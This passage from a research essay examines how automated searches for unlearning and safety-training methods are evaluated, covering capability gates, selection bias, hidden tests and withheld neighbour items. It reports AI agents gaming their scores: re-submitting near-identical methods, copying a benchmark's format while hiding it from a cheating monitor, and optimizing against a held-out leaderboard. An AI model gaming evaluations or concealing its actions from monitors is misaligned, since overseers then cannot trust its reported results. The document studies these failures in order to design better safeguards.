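This agrees with the estimate by Chen and colleagues that the gate catches only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged. They also warn that their methods may harm capabilities they didn't measure, since the gate covers only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. The hidden benchmarks don't detect such harm, because they test whether the safety gains generalise.

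The gate is lenient partly because it flags a drop only when the two intervals don't overlap. At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, that takes a drop of 12.7 points, while a standard test of the difference between two scores would flag a drop of 9. A paired test can be more sensitive still, because both models answer the same questions. Suppose training makes a model fail 30 IFEval prompts that it used to pass, and pass 10 that it used to fail. The gate would allow this net loss of 10 points, but if training made gains and losses equally likely, a split of 30 to 10 or worse would happen only about once in 500 times.

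A gate like this would be poor at detecting narrow losses from unlearning. A random sample of 300 MMLU questions contains on average 3.5 on virology and 2.1 on computer security, so a model could get them all wrong and lose less than 2 points. The gate would be better at detecting a general collapse. LLMU's 13.3-point MMLU loss on Zephyr would fail it. The SCRUB model that kept 51.9% on MMLU but could hardly write would pass the MMLU test but very likely fail GSM8K and IFEval, which both require written answers.

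### Submitting the same method until it scores well

A search can also exploit random variation in the score. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to look for cheating after each run and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had re-run the same model to try for a higher score. One agent described its situation as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

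In 10 cases, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor. One agent planned to describe its format exercises as generic so that they wouldn't look like copies of IFEval's categories. These agents targeted the capability gate itself, and success would have raised the retention score without necessarily preserving the ability it is meant to measure.

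In a similar run at Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team studies automated research, a group of Claude agents had to teach a model combinations of made-up concepts. They were scored on held-out accuracy, and a result was valid only if it met a minimum level of coherence. One agent concluded that noise dominated the score and submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row. The coherence requirement did not prevent this, since near-copies of a method that passes will mostly pass too. Another agent stopped using the public test and optimized directly against the held-out one. The researcher at first thought the run had gone well.

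Even an honest search tends to overstate the winner's score, though less severely. If ten equally good methods have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer will on average score 1.5 points above its true level. With 150 methods, about the number Chen and colleagues compared to choose each winner, the expected inflation is 2.6 points, and they acknowledge this bias. EvoMU's results show a small example. Across five independent runs on TOFU's 5% task, the winner's utility averaged 0.63, while the main results report 0.65, which equals the best of the five.

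### Hidden tests, larger samples and withheld neighbours

The most common remedy is a hidden test. MLRC-Bench and FML-bench both let agents develop methods on one set of data, then measure the final choice on another. This removes the inflation from picking a score that was highest by chance, and exposes methods that fit particular questions. The evaluation-aware forget sets in CleanSlate are an extreme example of how access to the test can improve a forgetting score.

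Hiding a test protects it only while the search gets no feedback from it. In Arcadia Impact's run, a leaderboard showed the held-out score after every submission, so the agents could optimize it without seeing any test items. Chen and colleagues were more careful with their safety tests. They used one hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and treated it as a validation set from then on. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit that they had not used to select methods. For capability, however, they used the same three tests both to screen methods and as the final evidence of retention.

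A hidden test has the same gaps as a public one if it covers the same subjects. New questions split among subjects in the same proportions as MMLU would prevent a search from fitting the old questions, but averaging the scores would dilute a loss in one subject just as much.

Larger samples would make gates stricter. At 70% accuracy, Chen and colleagues' rule requires about 1,300 questions to detect a drop of 5 points and 3,600 to detect one of 3 points. The evaluator repeats the three tests for every method, so they chose small samples that would keep the tests to minutes. A search could screen methods with small samples and use larger ones for a few finalists.

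Requiring evidence that a method's loss is probably smaller than some limit, such as 5 points, would also help. Under the present rule, uncertainty favours the method, so a gate with fewer questions is easier to pass. With the new requirement, having fewer questions would make passing harder. The five methods with the largest IFEval losses would all have failed such a test.

Adding questions doesn't help much if few of them test the ability that was lost. Even with all of MMLU, the threshold for Zephyr is about 1.6 points, so CUT's 1.5-point loss would pass, although CUT reduced virology accuracy to chance. About 40 virology questions would be enough for the same rule to detect the loss.

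This is a strong argument for testing neighbour items and withholding them from the optimizer. An unlearning search could do so by keeping a neighbour set out of both the retain data and the selection score, then testing the selected method on it. EvoMU did not do this in its WMDP search, where MMLU was the only measure of utility. Chen and colleagues came closer in their experiments on larger models, where they also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals are a likely side effect of safety training, much as lost virology knowledge is a likely side effect of removing hazardous biology.

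Withheld neighbours have limits too. Someone must decide which neighbours the model should keep, and people disagree about that for subjects like virology. The items would also miss damage to distant topics, such as the damage to cooking and folklore questions that Ko and colleagues found by searching. They can also serve as a final test only once. If the winning method fails and the researchers move on to the runner-up, the items have become part of the selection, so an unbiased test of the runner-up requires new ones.
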